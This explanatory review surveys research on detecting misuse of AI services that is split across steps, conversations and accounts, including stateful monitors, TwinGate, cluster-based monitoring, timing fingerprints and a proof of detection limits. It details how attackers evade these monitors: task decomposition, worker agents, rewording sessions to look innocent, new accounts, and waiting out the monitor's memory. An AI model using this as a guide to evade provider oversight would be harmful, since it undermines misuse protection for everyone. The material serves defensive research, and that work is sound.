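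Anthropic's 2026 report contains one result from a broader search. The company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both beneficial and harmful uses. This search gives a better idea of how much innocent work surrounds the suspicious cases, but it includes only activity that Anthropic could connect to those institutions.

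A provider can also see only what happens on its own service. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could observe only how the attackers used Claude. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find. For example, a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its platform led Anthropic to an influence operation in Kenya.

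## Monitors that read one whole conversation

The simplest stateful defence is a second AI model that reads the conversation so far and decides, after each message or action, whether the conversation may continue. If a user asks for A, B and C in one conversation, this monitor can check the third request against the first two and their answers. It needs no other record of the user.

The decision also has to come early enough. In one attack from the Cisco Talos logs, the model objected only after it had supplied the tool the operator wanted.

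Reading messages together differs from adding up how suspicious each one looks. A running total typically adds the logarithm of each message's likelihood ratio. For requests that look just like ordinary ones, that logarithm is 0, so the total never rises. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a running-total monitor on jailbreaks, and it flagged only 12% of the successful ones.

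A monitor that reads the whole conversation can also use the combination of requests as evidence. Suppose 1% of ordinary conversations contain a request for A, 1% for B and 1% for C, and that these requests occur independently. One ordinary conversation in a million would contain all three. In practice, the parts of a legitimate project also tend to occur together, so the combination is weaker evidence than in this example, but no single message contains that evidence.

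### What the monitor reads, and when

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by which messages it reads, when it gives a score, and how it calculates the score.

A monitor that rereads the full transcript after every message is thorough but uses a lot of compute. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, it processes the equivalent of 465 messages, over 15 times as much text as a monitor that reads each message once. Checking only after the agent's messages reduces this.

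A monitor can work from a shortened transcript, but the method of shortening matters. In one monitor from the study, a model picked out at least five exact quotes from the conversation, and a second call scored them alongside the user's first message. This monitor detected split tasks about as well as one that read the full text. In an exploratory design, one model role read the material and summarised it for another, which gave the verdict. This design gave the maximum score to about a quarter of the harmless conversations, mostly because the summary biased the second role towards suspicion.

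A monitor can also leave out the agent's replies. One proposed with DecomposedHarm, a 2025 collection of split tasks, reads only the user's requests. Pramod and colleagues added the results from tools and tried it on prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The harmless test conversations contain the same planted instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent ignores them. A monitor that sees only the incoming text has little basis for telling the two apart, and its AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Including the agent's messages and asking the monitor about the agent's latest action raised the AUC to 0.85, but the same change lowered it slightly on split tasks, from 0.945 to 0.911.

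Checking a conversation after it ends can support an investigation or a ban, but it can't retrieve data that an agent has already sent. Checking before each reply or action prevents more harm but can delay the service. Cunningham and colleagues designed Anthropic's exchange classifier to check even more often, assessing each segment of an answer in the context of the full conversation as the model writes it.

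### Defining a timely flag

Most earlier tests recorded only whether a monitor flagged an attack. Pramod and colleagues also measured when. They marked three points in each harmful conversation:

- E is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself.
- O is the message in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal.
- O_exec is the first tool call from that point on, which carries out the goal.

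The harm window W runs from E to O_exec. At each point t that it checks, the monitor gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The first flag, t*, is the earliest point at which the score reaches the threshold. The monitor's task is then:

maximise P(t* falls in W, given a harmful conversation), subject to P(any flag, given a harmless conversation) ≤ 0.1

Suppose step A harms nobody, step B does some damage, and step C completes the goal. If the monitor's first flag is on A, it is early. The flag is on time if it comes after the agent commits to B but before the action that completes C, and late if it comes after that action. Only the first flag counts, so a monitor that flags A gets no credit for also flagging B.

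By this definition, B is harmful on its own, which departs from a strict decomposition attack. In about 60% of the conversations with a harm window, the agent committed to something harmful before committing to the final goal. A check on single actions could catch many of these attacks without using the conversation history.

### Making the test conversations

The split tasks were 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of user requests from DecomposedHarm. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tools' results, so no real tool ran. The researchers also made a second version of each harmful conversation, with unrelated harmless requests inserted into about half of the gaps between steps. The benchmark contains about 6,200 conversations, including the prompt injections and a set of refusals.

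Gemma knew the attacker's goal while it wrote, which could have left clues for the monitors. To check, the researchers regenerated 50 conversations without telling it the goal. The AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. The conversations may still contain other signs that they are synthetic.

The position of E is less certain. Claude Opus 5 chose the message for every split task, and GPT-5.6 Sol picked the same one in 27 of 40 test cases. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations, Claude found no action that was harmful in itself, so the timing results exclude them.

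### Most flags come early

The study compared 17 monitors: 14 prompts for general-purpose models and three set-ups of ready-made safety classifiers. The table shows six of the prompts, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. For recall and the first timing column, the researchers chose the best threshold that flagged no more than 10% of the harmless test conversations. For the last column, they set the threshold beforehand on separate harmless conversations, as a provider would have to.

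| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Recall | First flag in window | In window, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | Agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole conversation | Agent's action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Whole conversation, prompt adapted from DecomposedHarm | Agent's action | 93.7% | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| Quotes from the conversation | Agent's behaviour | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
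| Whole conversation | Overall intent of the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Requests and tool results | Overall intent of the tasks | 94.4% | 13.6% | 2.6% |

The first four monitors, which judge the agent's actions, raised their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of harmful conversations. With Qwen3.6 27B as the monitor, the range was 36% to 54%.

Nearly all the flags that weren't on time were early, so these figures don't mean that half or more of the attacks succeeded. With its threshold set beforehand, the monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's action flagged 21% of attacks on time, 74% early and fewer than 1% late, and missed 4%. A provider that used this threshold and ended each conversation at the first flag would have stopped about 95% of these attacks before completion, but also 13% of the harmless conversations.

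Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting a document that the agent hadn't yet sent. Two were for steps that were already harmful, where the label was probably too late. There was no good reason for the other one.

Stopping an attacker during preparation is a success for the provider, but ordinary users may prepare in the same way. A monitor that stops a conversation at an early step because a harmful request might follow would stop those users too. The benchmark doesn't measure how often this would happen, because its harmless conversations are ordinary tasks with several steps, rather than conversations that begin with the same requests as an attack and then turn to something legitimate.

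More history can make the timing worse. Averaged over 500 random choices of the harmless conversations used to set the threshold, the monitor that read one message at a time put its first flag in the window 33% of the time, compared with 26% for the one that read everything and judged the action. Presumably, the history lets a monitor predict where a conversation is going before anything harmful happens. Much of the poor timing of the monitor that read everything and judged intent came from flagging the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, it put its first flag in the window 41% of the time, up from 17%.

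The 10% limit is a more serious problem because it is far too loose for a service that monitors every user. The researchers also considered a 2% limit for their three main monitors on both kinds of attack. With Gemma, five of the six combinations of monitor and attack had no usable threshold, because more than 2% of harmless conversations received the highest score. Monitors like these could select conversations for a closer check, but they are too imprecise to block users automatically.

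The inserted harmless requests lowered Gemma's recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so they did little to hide the attack. Even a small model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks when it read the whole conversation. Asking for longer reasoning made Gemma write 49 to 80 times as much text and raised its AUC by 0.013 to 0.036, but made Qwen3.6 slightly worse.

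These tests used fixed conversations, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the monitor. In a small additional experiment, Gemma rewrote the agent's descriptions of its actions to make them look innocent but left the actions unchanged. This fooled the monitors on at most 2 of 40 split tasks, but a real attacker could also change the actions.

### Why monitors flag refused requests

Pramod and colleagues altered copies of 548 harmful conversations so that the agent refuses just before the first harmful action. Since the agent never does anything harmful in these copies, they count every flag as a false positive. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies. The monitor that judged overall intent flagged 82% to 99% with nine of the ten models tested.

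The monitors that judged actions almost never raised a flag because of the refusal itself. They had already flagged the preparation, as they did in the attacks that went ahead.

The intent monitor also gave high scores to refusals, with most models rating the refusal message 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10. An agent that declines usually explains its concern, for instance that the tasks appear to enable fraud, and a monitor that rates the purpose of the whole conversation treats this explanation as confirming a harmful purpose. But refusals account for only a small part of the false positives. With Gemma, the monitor had already flagged 88% of the copies before the harmful step, and the refusal added about 8 percentage points.

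Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what the provider uses it for. It takes up a reviewer's time without preventing anything, since the agent was about to decline anyway, but a provider that investigates users might still want to know about the attempt. Harmless users face a greater danger if an agent wrongly refuses an ordinary request, because an intent monitor may then treat the refusal as evidence against them. The benchmark doesn't measure this, because all the requests in its refusal set belong to harmful tasks.

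### Defences that reason about the path of a dialogue

Instead of adding a separate monitor, developers can train the answering model to assess the conversation before it replies. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this in four steps:

1. It looks for 11 signs of manipulation, including gradual escalation and task splitting.
2. It writes an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the user's aims, and rates how plausible each is.
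3. It combines these into a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers normally, answers cautiously or declines, depending on the score.

Across seven kinds of multi-turn jailbreak, average attack success fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. With the best competing defence, it was 31.4%. On two kinds of attack that weren't in the training data, success was still about 20%.

The training appears to have little effect on harmless users. The trained model fully answered 93.3% of sensitive but harmless prompts, compared with 93.0% before training and 53.1% for the best competing defence. Miah and colleagues included 600 sensitive but harmless conversations in their data, which probably helped. However, the test prompts were single messages, so the results don't show how often the model would interrupt a long, legitimate project on a sensitive subject. The assessment also adds about 250 tokens (short pieces of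 text) to each ordinary reply.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, avoid training and calculate a running risk score:

risk = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

R rates the current message from 1 to 5. H is the history's contribution to the risk, which rises if the conversation suggests a harmful aim or if the previous answer might have helped an attacker. The model answers normally up to a risk of 2, answers with restrictions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. If H is 2, a message that looks completely harmless gets 1 + 2 = 3, so the model restricts its answer. A message rated 3 gets 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, so the model refuses, though it would have given a restricted answer without the history. The model also adds a penalty when the risk keeps rising or stays level over three turns.

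THRD reduced the success rates of two multi-turn attacks from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. Refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test of excessive caution, rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models tested. The checks took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single consumer graphics card.

Another drawback of THRD, which XSTest can't measure, is that after one refusal the system refuses everything else in that conversation. Removing this rule raised attack success in one test from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the rule does stop some attackers who try again. But if the system wrongly refused 1% of an ordinary user's messages, independently of each other, it would lock that user out of 18% of 20-message conversations.

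Improving a model's safety can also make it refuse many more harmless requests. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to assess the user's intent and write down a decision before each reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe responses in multi-turn tests rose from 59.9% to 90–93%, depending on the training method, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 10% to 20–22%. Against a collection of human-written attacks, only 59–71% of responses were safe.

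All three studies mainly tested jailbreaks, so they don't show how well the defences would work against a split task in which every answer is permissible.

### A new conversation empties the memory

If the user opens a new conversation for each of A, B and C, the monitor starts each one with an empty transcript. When the request for C arrives, the monitor has no more information than a per-request safeguard would, however well it reasons about a dialogue. THRD's risk score and its ban on further answers don't carry over either, so a user who is refused can start again in a new conversation.

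*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) measured this loss on 26 attacks spread over many sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging one session at a time, caught all 26 when some sessions looked suspicious on their own. After another model reworded as many of those sessions as it could to look harmless, Claude caught only 14.

Giving the same model all the sessions at once didn't solve the problem. The model caught 23 of the original attacks and 13 of the reworded ones, even though the text fitted easily within its context window. A third version, which kept only the 50 entries ranked most informative, caught 25 of the original attacks and 19 of the reworded ones.

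The shorter memory also caused fewer false alarms. On 14 harmless cases designed to resemble attacks, the model wrongly flagged 9 when it judged sessions separately, 7 with the full log and 3 with the selected entries. These numbers are small, and Azarafrooz presents them as a first look at the designs, not as precise rankings. They suggest that a monitor with a longer memory also needs a good way to choose what to keep, which Brown and colleagues try to provide with their per-user buffer.

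The same gap appears when an attacker gives each part to a different AI agent, since each agent has its own conversation. Pramod and colleagues point out that the agent handing out the work has every request in its transcript, which makes that transcript the natural place to monitor. This works only if the provider can read the transcript. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the software that connected the work ran outside the Claude sessions, so a monitor reading one session at a time would have missed it.

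## Monitors that compare conversations across accounts

When requests A, B and C come from three accounts, the provider still has all three conversations in its logs. It can search them for related requests even if it doesn't know who owns the accounts.

Anthropic was already comparing conversations across accounts in 2024, but too slowly to stop an attack in progress. *Clio* (2024), the company's paper on a system that groups conversations by subject, describes a cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinating, which Anthropic's rules forbid. A few authorised staff reviewed the suspicious clusters by hand.

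Companies have since tried to make such comparisons closer to the time of the request. OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra it improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations. According to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic opened a public test in November 2026 of a tool that flags misuse spread over many requests. But providers don't disclose how they detect coordinated accounts, as *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) points out. The most detailed public evidence comes from research prototypes, two of which judge each request as it arrives.

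### An attack divided among many agents

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues first built the attack they wanted to detect. The attacker runs a supervising agent, which gives narrow tasks to worker agents on a commercial service and combines the results. No worker receives the overall goal. A standard monitor, which scores one agent's context at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks.

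The researchers tested the attack on ten hard exercises from Cybench, a collection of hacking-contest problems. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone. As the supervisor of ten GPT-5.2 workers, it solved 36.7% when it presented the jobs as ordinary engineering and 40.0% when it didn't, so the disguise lowered its success rate little, if at all. With twenty workers, success fell to 20.0%, so dividing the work further evidently doesn't always help.

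A stronger supervisor, GLM-5, however, solved 90% of the exercises with or without disguised GPT-5.2 workers. A perfect monitor on the commercial service would therefore have made almost no difference to an attacker who could run GLM-5.

### One request's path through the monitor

Suppose a worker agent sends a request for B. The monitor first scores how suspicious this conversation looks on its own. The score may be far too low to justify a block, but the monitor keeps it as weak evidence.

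Next, the monitor computes an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The monitor then finds the existing cluster of requests whose centre is closest to the new vector. If the requests for A and C concerned the same kind of work, they may already be in that cluster, whichever accounts they came from.

Each cluster has a buffer of its most suspicious conversations. Brown and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar buffer for each user, but this one collects evidence by subject, so opening a new account doesn't empty it.

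The last step takes the most compute and runs only if the request or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicion. A language model receives a summary of the cluster and excerpts from the buffer, with the most suspicious first. Each excerpt includes its score and a session identifier. The model then decides whether to allow the request.

The session identifiers let this model distinguish one persistent user from a pattern across many sessions. The researchers instruct it to give much more weight to related hostile steps in different sessions than to repetition in one, and not to block a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or bug bounties. But they warn in the same instructions that their test policy is deliberately cautious and can block legitimate defensive work.

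### Why most requests skip the expensive step

Finding the nearest cluster takes little computation. With 1,000 clusters, the monitor makes 1,000 vector comparisons for each request, whereas comparing every pair of cluster centres would take 499,500. The monitor stops there for most ordinary requests, because neither the requests nor their clusters look suspicious enough, and the researchers report negligible added delay for about 99% of traffic. The monitor's memory use grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

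A monitor can be expensive to run even if it delays most users only briefly. If 1% of requests reached a model that cost 100 times as much to run as all the earlier steps, that model would double the average cost per request. The share of requests that reaches it depends on how much suspicious material the traffic contains, which is why the delay for the slowest requests varied from run to run.

### What comparing conversations adds

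The researchers tested the monitor on simulated data-centre traffic. In the table, recall counts whole attacks and the false-positive rate counts conversations.

| Harmless conversations for each attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Compares conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Reads one at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Compares conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |
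| 100 | Reads one at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

The monitor that compares conversations caught 6 to 12 percentage points more attacks than the standard monitor with the smaller amount of harmless traffic, and about 11 points more with the larger. Recall is lower in the bottom half of the table partly because the threshold was stricter. At a looser threshold, the comparing monitor caught 85.0% of attacks in the larger traffic and flagged 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to flag 9.01% to reach the same recall. With ten times as much harmless traffic, keeping recall near 85% required a false-positive rate roughly one and a half times as high. The researchers say the advantage over the standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large.

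Detection also came earlier. At the looser setting, the researchers' measure of delay was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. They count a missed attack at its full length, so part of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks.

At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly flag 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. At the test's ratio of harmless to attack conversations, that million would come with 10,000 attack conversations. If the monitor flagged every conversation in the attacks it caught, and those attacks were of average size, it would correctly flag 6,580 conversations, so 31% of its flags would be correct.

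Attacks on a real service are presumably much rarer. With 100 attack conversations per million harmless ones and the same error rates, about 66 flags would be correct, compared with 55 for the standard monitor. A provider that blocked every flagged user would still mostly block harmless ones.

### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. The conditions favoured them because they could look up the monitor's suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and clear its memory to start again. Their targets were mostly exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve and their own weaker model couldn't, so a success would indicate real uplift.

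The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which the attackers tried to mislead the reviewing model with false material. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation, but with so few sessions, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Together, these two groups make up less than a quarter of the sessions.

The researchers changed the design to address two weaknesses that the exercise exposed. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version checks a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in the buffers too long and caused false alarms, so the monitor now removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious evidence.

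Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People who develop a jailbreak tend to try many variants, and they reused these variants even after switching accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

The researchers say their monitor helps against distributed misuse but does not solve it. An attacker who works hard enough to obscure the task can still hide evidence and finish part of the work.

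### Recognising a shared aim in unrelated requests

A general-purpose embedding puts requests near each other when they are about similar topics, but the parts of a harmful task may be about different ones. If one request concerns electronics and another concerns shipping, their vectors can be far apart even though the same plan needs both.

TwinGate uses two encoders, small models that turn a request into a vector. One is an existing model that the developers leave unchanged, and its vectors represent what the text literally says. They train the other to produce similar vectors for requests that serve the same harmful aim. The system uses no account names, network addresses or session identifiers, and treats everyone's requests as a single anonymous stream.

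The training uses harmful tasks that several models have already split into pieces. For each piece i in a training batch, the error is:

error(i) = −average over partners p of ln [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ]

Here z is a request's vector, and zᵢ·zₚ measures how similar two vectors are. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The partners are other pieces of the same task, and the sum covers every other request in the batch, including the partners. The constant τ sets how sharply the error responds to differences in similarity.

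Suppose τ is 0.2 and the batch contains just one partner and one harmless request. If the piece has a similarity of 0.2 to its partner and 0.6 to the harmless request, the error is 2.13. After training changes those similarities to 0.8 and 0.1, the error falls to 0.03. Training thus makes the pieces of one task more similar to each other and less similar to harmless requests.

Only harmful pieces have partners, so the training never pulls harmless requests towards each other, although they do appear in the sum. This leaves requests about ordinary subjects such as cooking and programming spread out. When the researchers trained a version that also pulled harmless requests together, performance collapsed.

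The developers also pair each piece with the complete harmful task during training. Two pieces with nothing obvious in common can then end up near each other because both move towards the whole task. Removing the complete tasks made detection substantially worse. So did replacing the trained encoder with a larger general-purpose one, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the training.

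### Why the frozen encoder is needed

When a request arrives, the system compares it with everything in its memory and applies these rules in order:

1. If the frozen encoder finds an earlier request that says nearly the same thing, repeat the decision on that earlier request.
2. Otherwise, if the trained encoder finds an earlier request with a sufficiently similar aim, block the new one.
3. Otherwise, allow it.

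If A arrives first, nothing in memory matches it, so the system allows it. When B arrives, its content differs from A's, but the trained encoder places the two close together, so the system blocks B.

Without the first rule, the trained encoder would block many popular questions the second time someone asked them, because identical requests have identical vectors and therefore the highest possible similarity. The frozen encoder detects the repetition and keeps the earlier approval. Removing this check clearly reduced performance even on a test collection from which the researchers had already deleted repeated requests, which are common in real traffic.

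However, the first rule applies to approvals as well as refusals. Once the system has blocked a request, it blocks anyone who later asks nearly the same thing, but if it has allowed an ordinary user's request for A, it also allows an attacker's request for A worded the same way. A part is therefore harder to protect when many ordinary users ask for it.

### TwinGate's results

The researchers assembled 3.62 million requests, including the pieces of 8,681 harmful tasks and about 250,000 harmless ones. The same three models split both kinds of task, so the system couldn't succeed just by recognising a model's writing style. The researchers kept about a tenth of the tasks out of training and used them for testing.

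TwinGate caught more than 76% of the harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Among the baselines, a monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests came closest to TwinGate's recall, but its false-positive rate was above 10%. In one test, TwinGate first blocked the attacker at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received an average of between one and two answers.

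Requiring more evidence before blocking didn't help. When the researchers required two matching earlier requests instead of one, recall fell from 77% to 73% and the first block came later, at request 3.40. With three required matches, recall fell to 51%.

The 0.2% false-positive rate is per request and the clustering monitor's 1.47% is per conversation, so the two aren't directly comparable. If each request independently had a 0.2% chance of a false positive, about 2% of ten-request conversations would contain at least one, so the two systems' false-positive rates may be much closer than they appear.

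The harmless requests were also fairly easy to classify. They came from general collections of instructions, and the researchers discarded any that Llama Guard or the original collection marked as unsafe. This presumably removed many legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, which are the most likely to be wrongly blocked. The harmful tasks came from standard collections such as HarmBench, whose tasks a small open-weight model can mostly complete unaided. The test therefore measures how well the system recognises split tasks, but not how much uplift a block prevents.

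To test generalisation, the researchers left one of the three task-splitting models out of the monitor's training. The monitor was only slightly worse at detecting that model's attacks. But the omitted model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is closely related to one that remained, Qwen3-32B, so tasks split by a person might be a harder test.

TwinGate held up well against an automated attacker that could react to blocks. The attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and about 9% of the time with TwinGate. The attacker's failed attempts stayed in memory and made later pieces easier to recognise. Rewording the requests raised the success rate to about 16%. An attacker who used a complete copy of the trained encoder to optimise each request reached 18%. Attempts to poison the memory into blocking harmless users had no noticeable effect on the false-positive rate.

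The paper also gives a theoretical limit on evasion. Pieces that escape the second rule must lie at least a minimum angle apart, so only so many fit in the region that serves one harmful aim. If r is that angle, R the region's angular radius and d its number of dimensions, the limit is:

number of evasive pieces ≤ (2R/r)ᵈ

The result gives little reassurance by itself. If 2R is twice r and d is 10, the limit is 1,024 pieces, but an attack may need only three. The experiments are better evidence of the system's strength than the theorem is.

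### An hour of memory

Encoders are much smaller than the language models that many monitors use. On four Nvidia A100 processors, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for safety filters that use models with around 7 billion parameters. It reached a decision on 99% of requests in under 300 milliseconds, and a service can run it while the main model is still processing the prompt.

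Memory is a tighter limit. One processor with 40 gigabytes can hold the vectors of about 6 million requests. At 7 million, the delay for the slowest 1% of requests jumped to more than 840 milliseconds. At 1,700 requests per second, 6 million requests arrive in just under an hour. If the monitor dropped its oldest entries to make room, an attacker could evade it by waiting longer than that between requests.

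The researchers reduce this problem by merging similar old requests into one entry and discarding entries that have gone longest without a match. They tested the method with the pieces of each attack spread as far apart in the traffic as possible. Performance held up when the memory had room for 25% of all requests, weakened noticeably at 15%, and deteriorated badly at 10%.

That extends an hour to about four. At the same rate, a day of traffic is 147 million requests, and storing a quarter of them would require seven such processors for each encoder's database. A large provider could afford this, or use a database designed for larger collections, but either way it would also have to store traces of many more people's requests for longer.

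### Strangers with similar questions

The two systems make different bets about what an attack looks like in the traffic.

| | Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | *TwinGate* |
|---|---|---|
| What the system compares | Agents' conversations | Single requests |
| What brings the parts together | General similarity of the text | Learned similarity of harmful aims |
| Evidence needed for a block | Accumulated suspicion, then a language model's verdict | One earlier request with a matching aim |
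| Information about the source | Session identifiers | None |

The clustering monitor depends on the parts of an attack leaving repeated, related and at least slightly suspicious evidence. If every part looks ordinary, their cluster may never reach the threshold for review. TwinGate can detect an attack even if no part looks suspicious by itself, but only if the attack resembles the harmful aims in its training data closely enough.

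Neither kind of similarity shows that the requests came from the same person, which matters more across accounts than within one conversation. If ordinary users request each of parts A, B and C once in every million requests, hardly any single conversation will contain all three. But a shared memory of 6 million requests will contain about six requests for each part, and the chance that all three are present is more than 99%. Finding all three in the shared memory is therefore almost no evidence of a split task, although finding them in one person's conversation would be strong evidence.

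Real events make such coincidences more common. When a serious software flaw becomes public, thousands of administrators may ask on the same day how to find, test and repair affected systems. Their requests are related, arrive close together and form a coherent sequence, as the requests in a distributed attack might.

Shared material is much stronger evidence that accounts are connected when it is distinctive. Two strangers are unlikely to write the same long, peculiar jailbreak, so finding variants of one in several accounts is good evidence of a connection, but strangers can easily ask the same ordinary question about part A. This may explain why the clustering monitor did unexpectedly well against jailbreaks, and why the matched benign request remains the hard case. When Sun and colleagues later tested adapted versions of both designs against such requests, neither blocked any attacks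 at settings that kept wrong blocks within their limits.

### Evidence from timing

A provider can also look for connections that don't depend on what the requests are about. Khilar studied large campaigns that copy a model through many accounts, using software that chooses which account sends each request. This software can leave a pattern in when requests start and answers finish.

Suppose eight automated workers share 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request from another account. If they pause only briefly, about eight accounts are busy at any moment. Forty unrelated users who were each busy a fifth of the time would also average eight, but the number would fluctuate. The ratio that captures the difference is:

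R = variance of the total number of active requests ÷ sum of the variances for the individual accounts

For the unrelated users, both quantities are 40 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 6.4, so R is 1. If the workers keep the total at exactly eight, its variance is 0 and so is R. A value well below 1 suggests that the accounts are taking turns.

The timing method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts. In Khilar's earlier test, an alarm based on content identified only 12–31% of a campaign's accounts. Starting from 20% of the accounts in a group, the timing method ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for several kinds of account-sharing software. In records from a real service, it picked out two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be relaying requests in rotation.

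However, one of the groups of accounts that the method successfully linked in the tests belonged to a legitimate company that spread its work over several accounts. Khilar writes that timing shows that accounts "share machinery, not why". The method also needs a steady flow of requests, which an attacker who sends A, B and C by hand from three accounts does not produce. By contrast, the three copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

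## When accounts cannot be linked: a proof of the limits

When timing doesn't help, the provider still has the text of every request. Sun and colleagues worked out how much the best possible monitor could do with that text, then tested ten policies to see how close real monitors come to that limit.

Their model distinguishes visible groups, which the provider can observe, from access coalitions, on which the harm depends. A visible group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for instance because they came from one account. An access coalition is a party that receives a set of answers and can combine them. Someone with three unlinkable accounts is one coalition with three visible groups, while a reseller's account may be one visible group that serves a dozen coalitions.

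In the model, the defender has every past request from every user, the correct visible group for each, unlimited computing power and, optionally, perfect knowledge of which part each request asks for. It must decide on each request before releasing the answer, without knowing what will come later. Any limit on this defender also applies to a real monitor with the same information or less.

### Two worlds with the same log

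In the two imaginary worlds described earlier, the log contains the same requests for A, B and C. One person owns all three accounts in the first world, and three strangers own them in the second. Suppose the requests arrive on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday.

On Monday, any rule for allowing or blocking requests has the same input in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. On Tuesday, its input is the request for B and Monday's history, which are also the same, so the decisions match again. The same reasoning applies on Wednesday. If the rule uses random numbers, we can give it the same ones in both worlds. The rule therefore either releases all three parts in both worlds, which lets the attack succeed, or blocks at least one in both, which denies an innocent stranger's request. Blocking everything would prevent the attack, but the provider still wouldn't know which world it was in.

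More analysis of the same log doesn't help. Embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries, draft answers and the model's internal activations are all computed from the requests, so they are the same in both worlds. If the provider kept retraining its monitor on the traffic, the monitor would also be the same in both worlds.

This argument shows only that both worlds are possible, not which is more likely. If 99 out of 100 such logs came from attackers, a provider could reasonably block the request for C without being certain. Sun and colleagues accept that wording, timing and account history can make one explanation more likely than the other. To derive a numerical limit, they need an assumption about how closely attackers resemble ordinary users.

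### The limit for one attempt

The proof assumes what the paper calls role exchangeability. Suppose one attacker and ten ordinary users ask for A. Given everything the provider can observe, each of the eleven requests is equally likely to be the attacker's. A defence that blocks the attacker's request with probability 20% must then also block, on average, two of the ten ordinary users' requests.

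From this they derive the limit:

attack success ≥ 1 − B/D

Here B (unrelated to part B) is the expected number of matched benign requests that the defence blocks during the attack. D is the number it would have to block for full protection. If B is larger than D, the limit is zero.

The provider needs to withhold only one part, so D depends on the part with the fewest benign requests. If ordinary users send 10 requests for part A, 25 for part B and 40 for part C, then D = 10. If the provider is willing to block two benign requests, then B = 2 and the attack succeeds at least 1 − 2/10 = 80% of the time.

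A simple defence achieves exactly this. With probability 20%, it blocks every request for part A throughout the attack, and otherwise it blocks nothing. Dividing the blocking between parts does worse. Blocking part A 10% of the time and part B 4% of the time also blocks two benign requests on average, but it stops the attack at most 14% of the time.

When the provider protects several tasks, D is the sum of each task's smallest count. Two tasks whose least requested parts have 4 and 6 benign requests also give D = 10. The defence should make one random choice for both tasks. If it chose separately, with a 20% chance of stopping each task, an attacker who would be satisfied with either result would fail only 4% of the time.

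The theorem also assumes that the attacker fixes the requests, their order and the accounts in advance, and tries each part once. It assumes that the listed parts are the only way to complete the task, and that no request counts towards more than one part or task. If tasks share parts, one block can protect several tasks. In the researchers' collection, having 80% of the parts shared reduced the burden of full protection by about a quarter.

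### When ordinary users come back

Role exchangeability fails if the provider can recognise ordinary users. Suppose a company's engineers ask for A every week through the same account, while the attacker asks for A through a new one. The provider can then block each new account's first request for A. The company loses only its first request, while an attacker with only one attempt gets nothing.

Sun and colleagues calculated how many of 11,393 matched benign requests a defence would have to block to give full protection for their 91 tasks. If all the benign requests for a given part come from one stable account, the defence has to block only 91 requests (0.80%), one for each task. If the same requests come from ordinary users who all arrive through new accounts, as the attacker does, it has to block 1,998 (17.54%).

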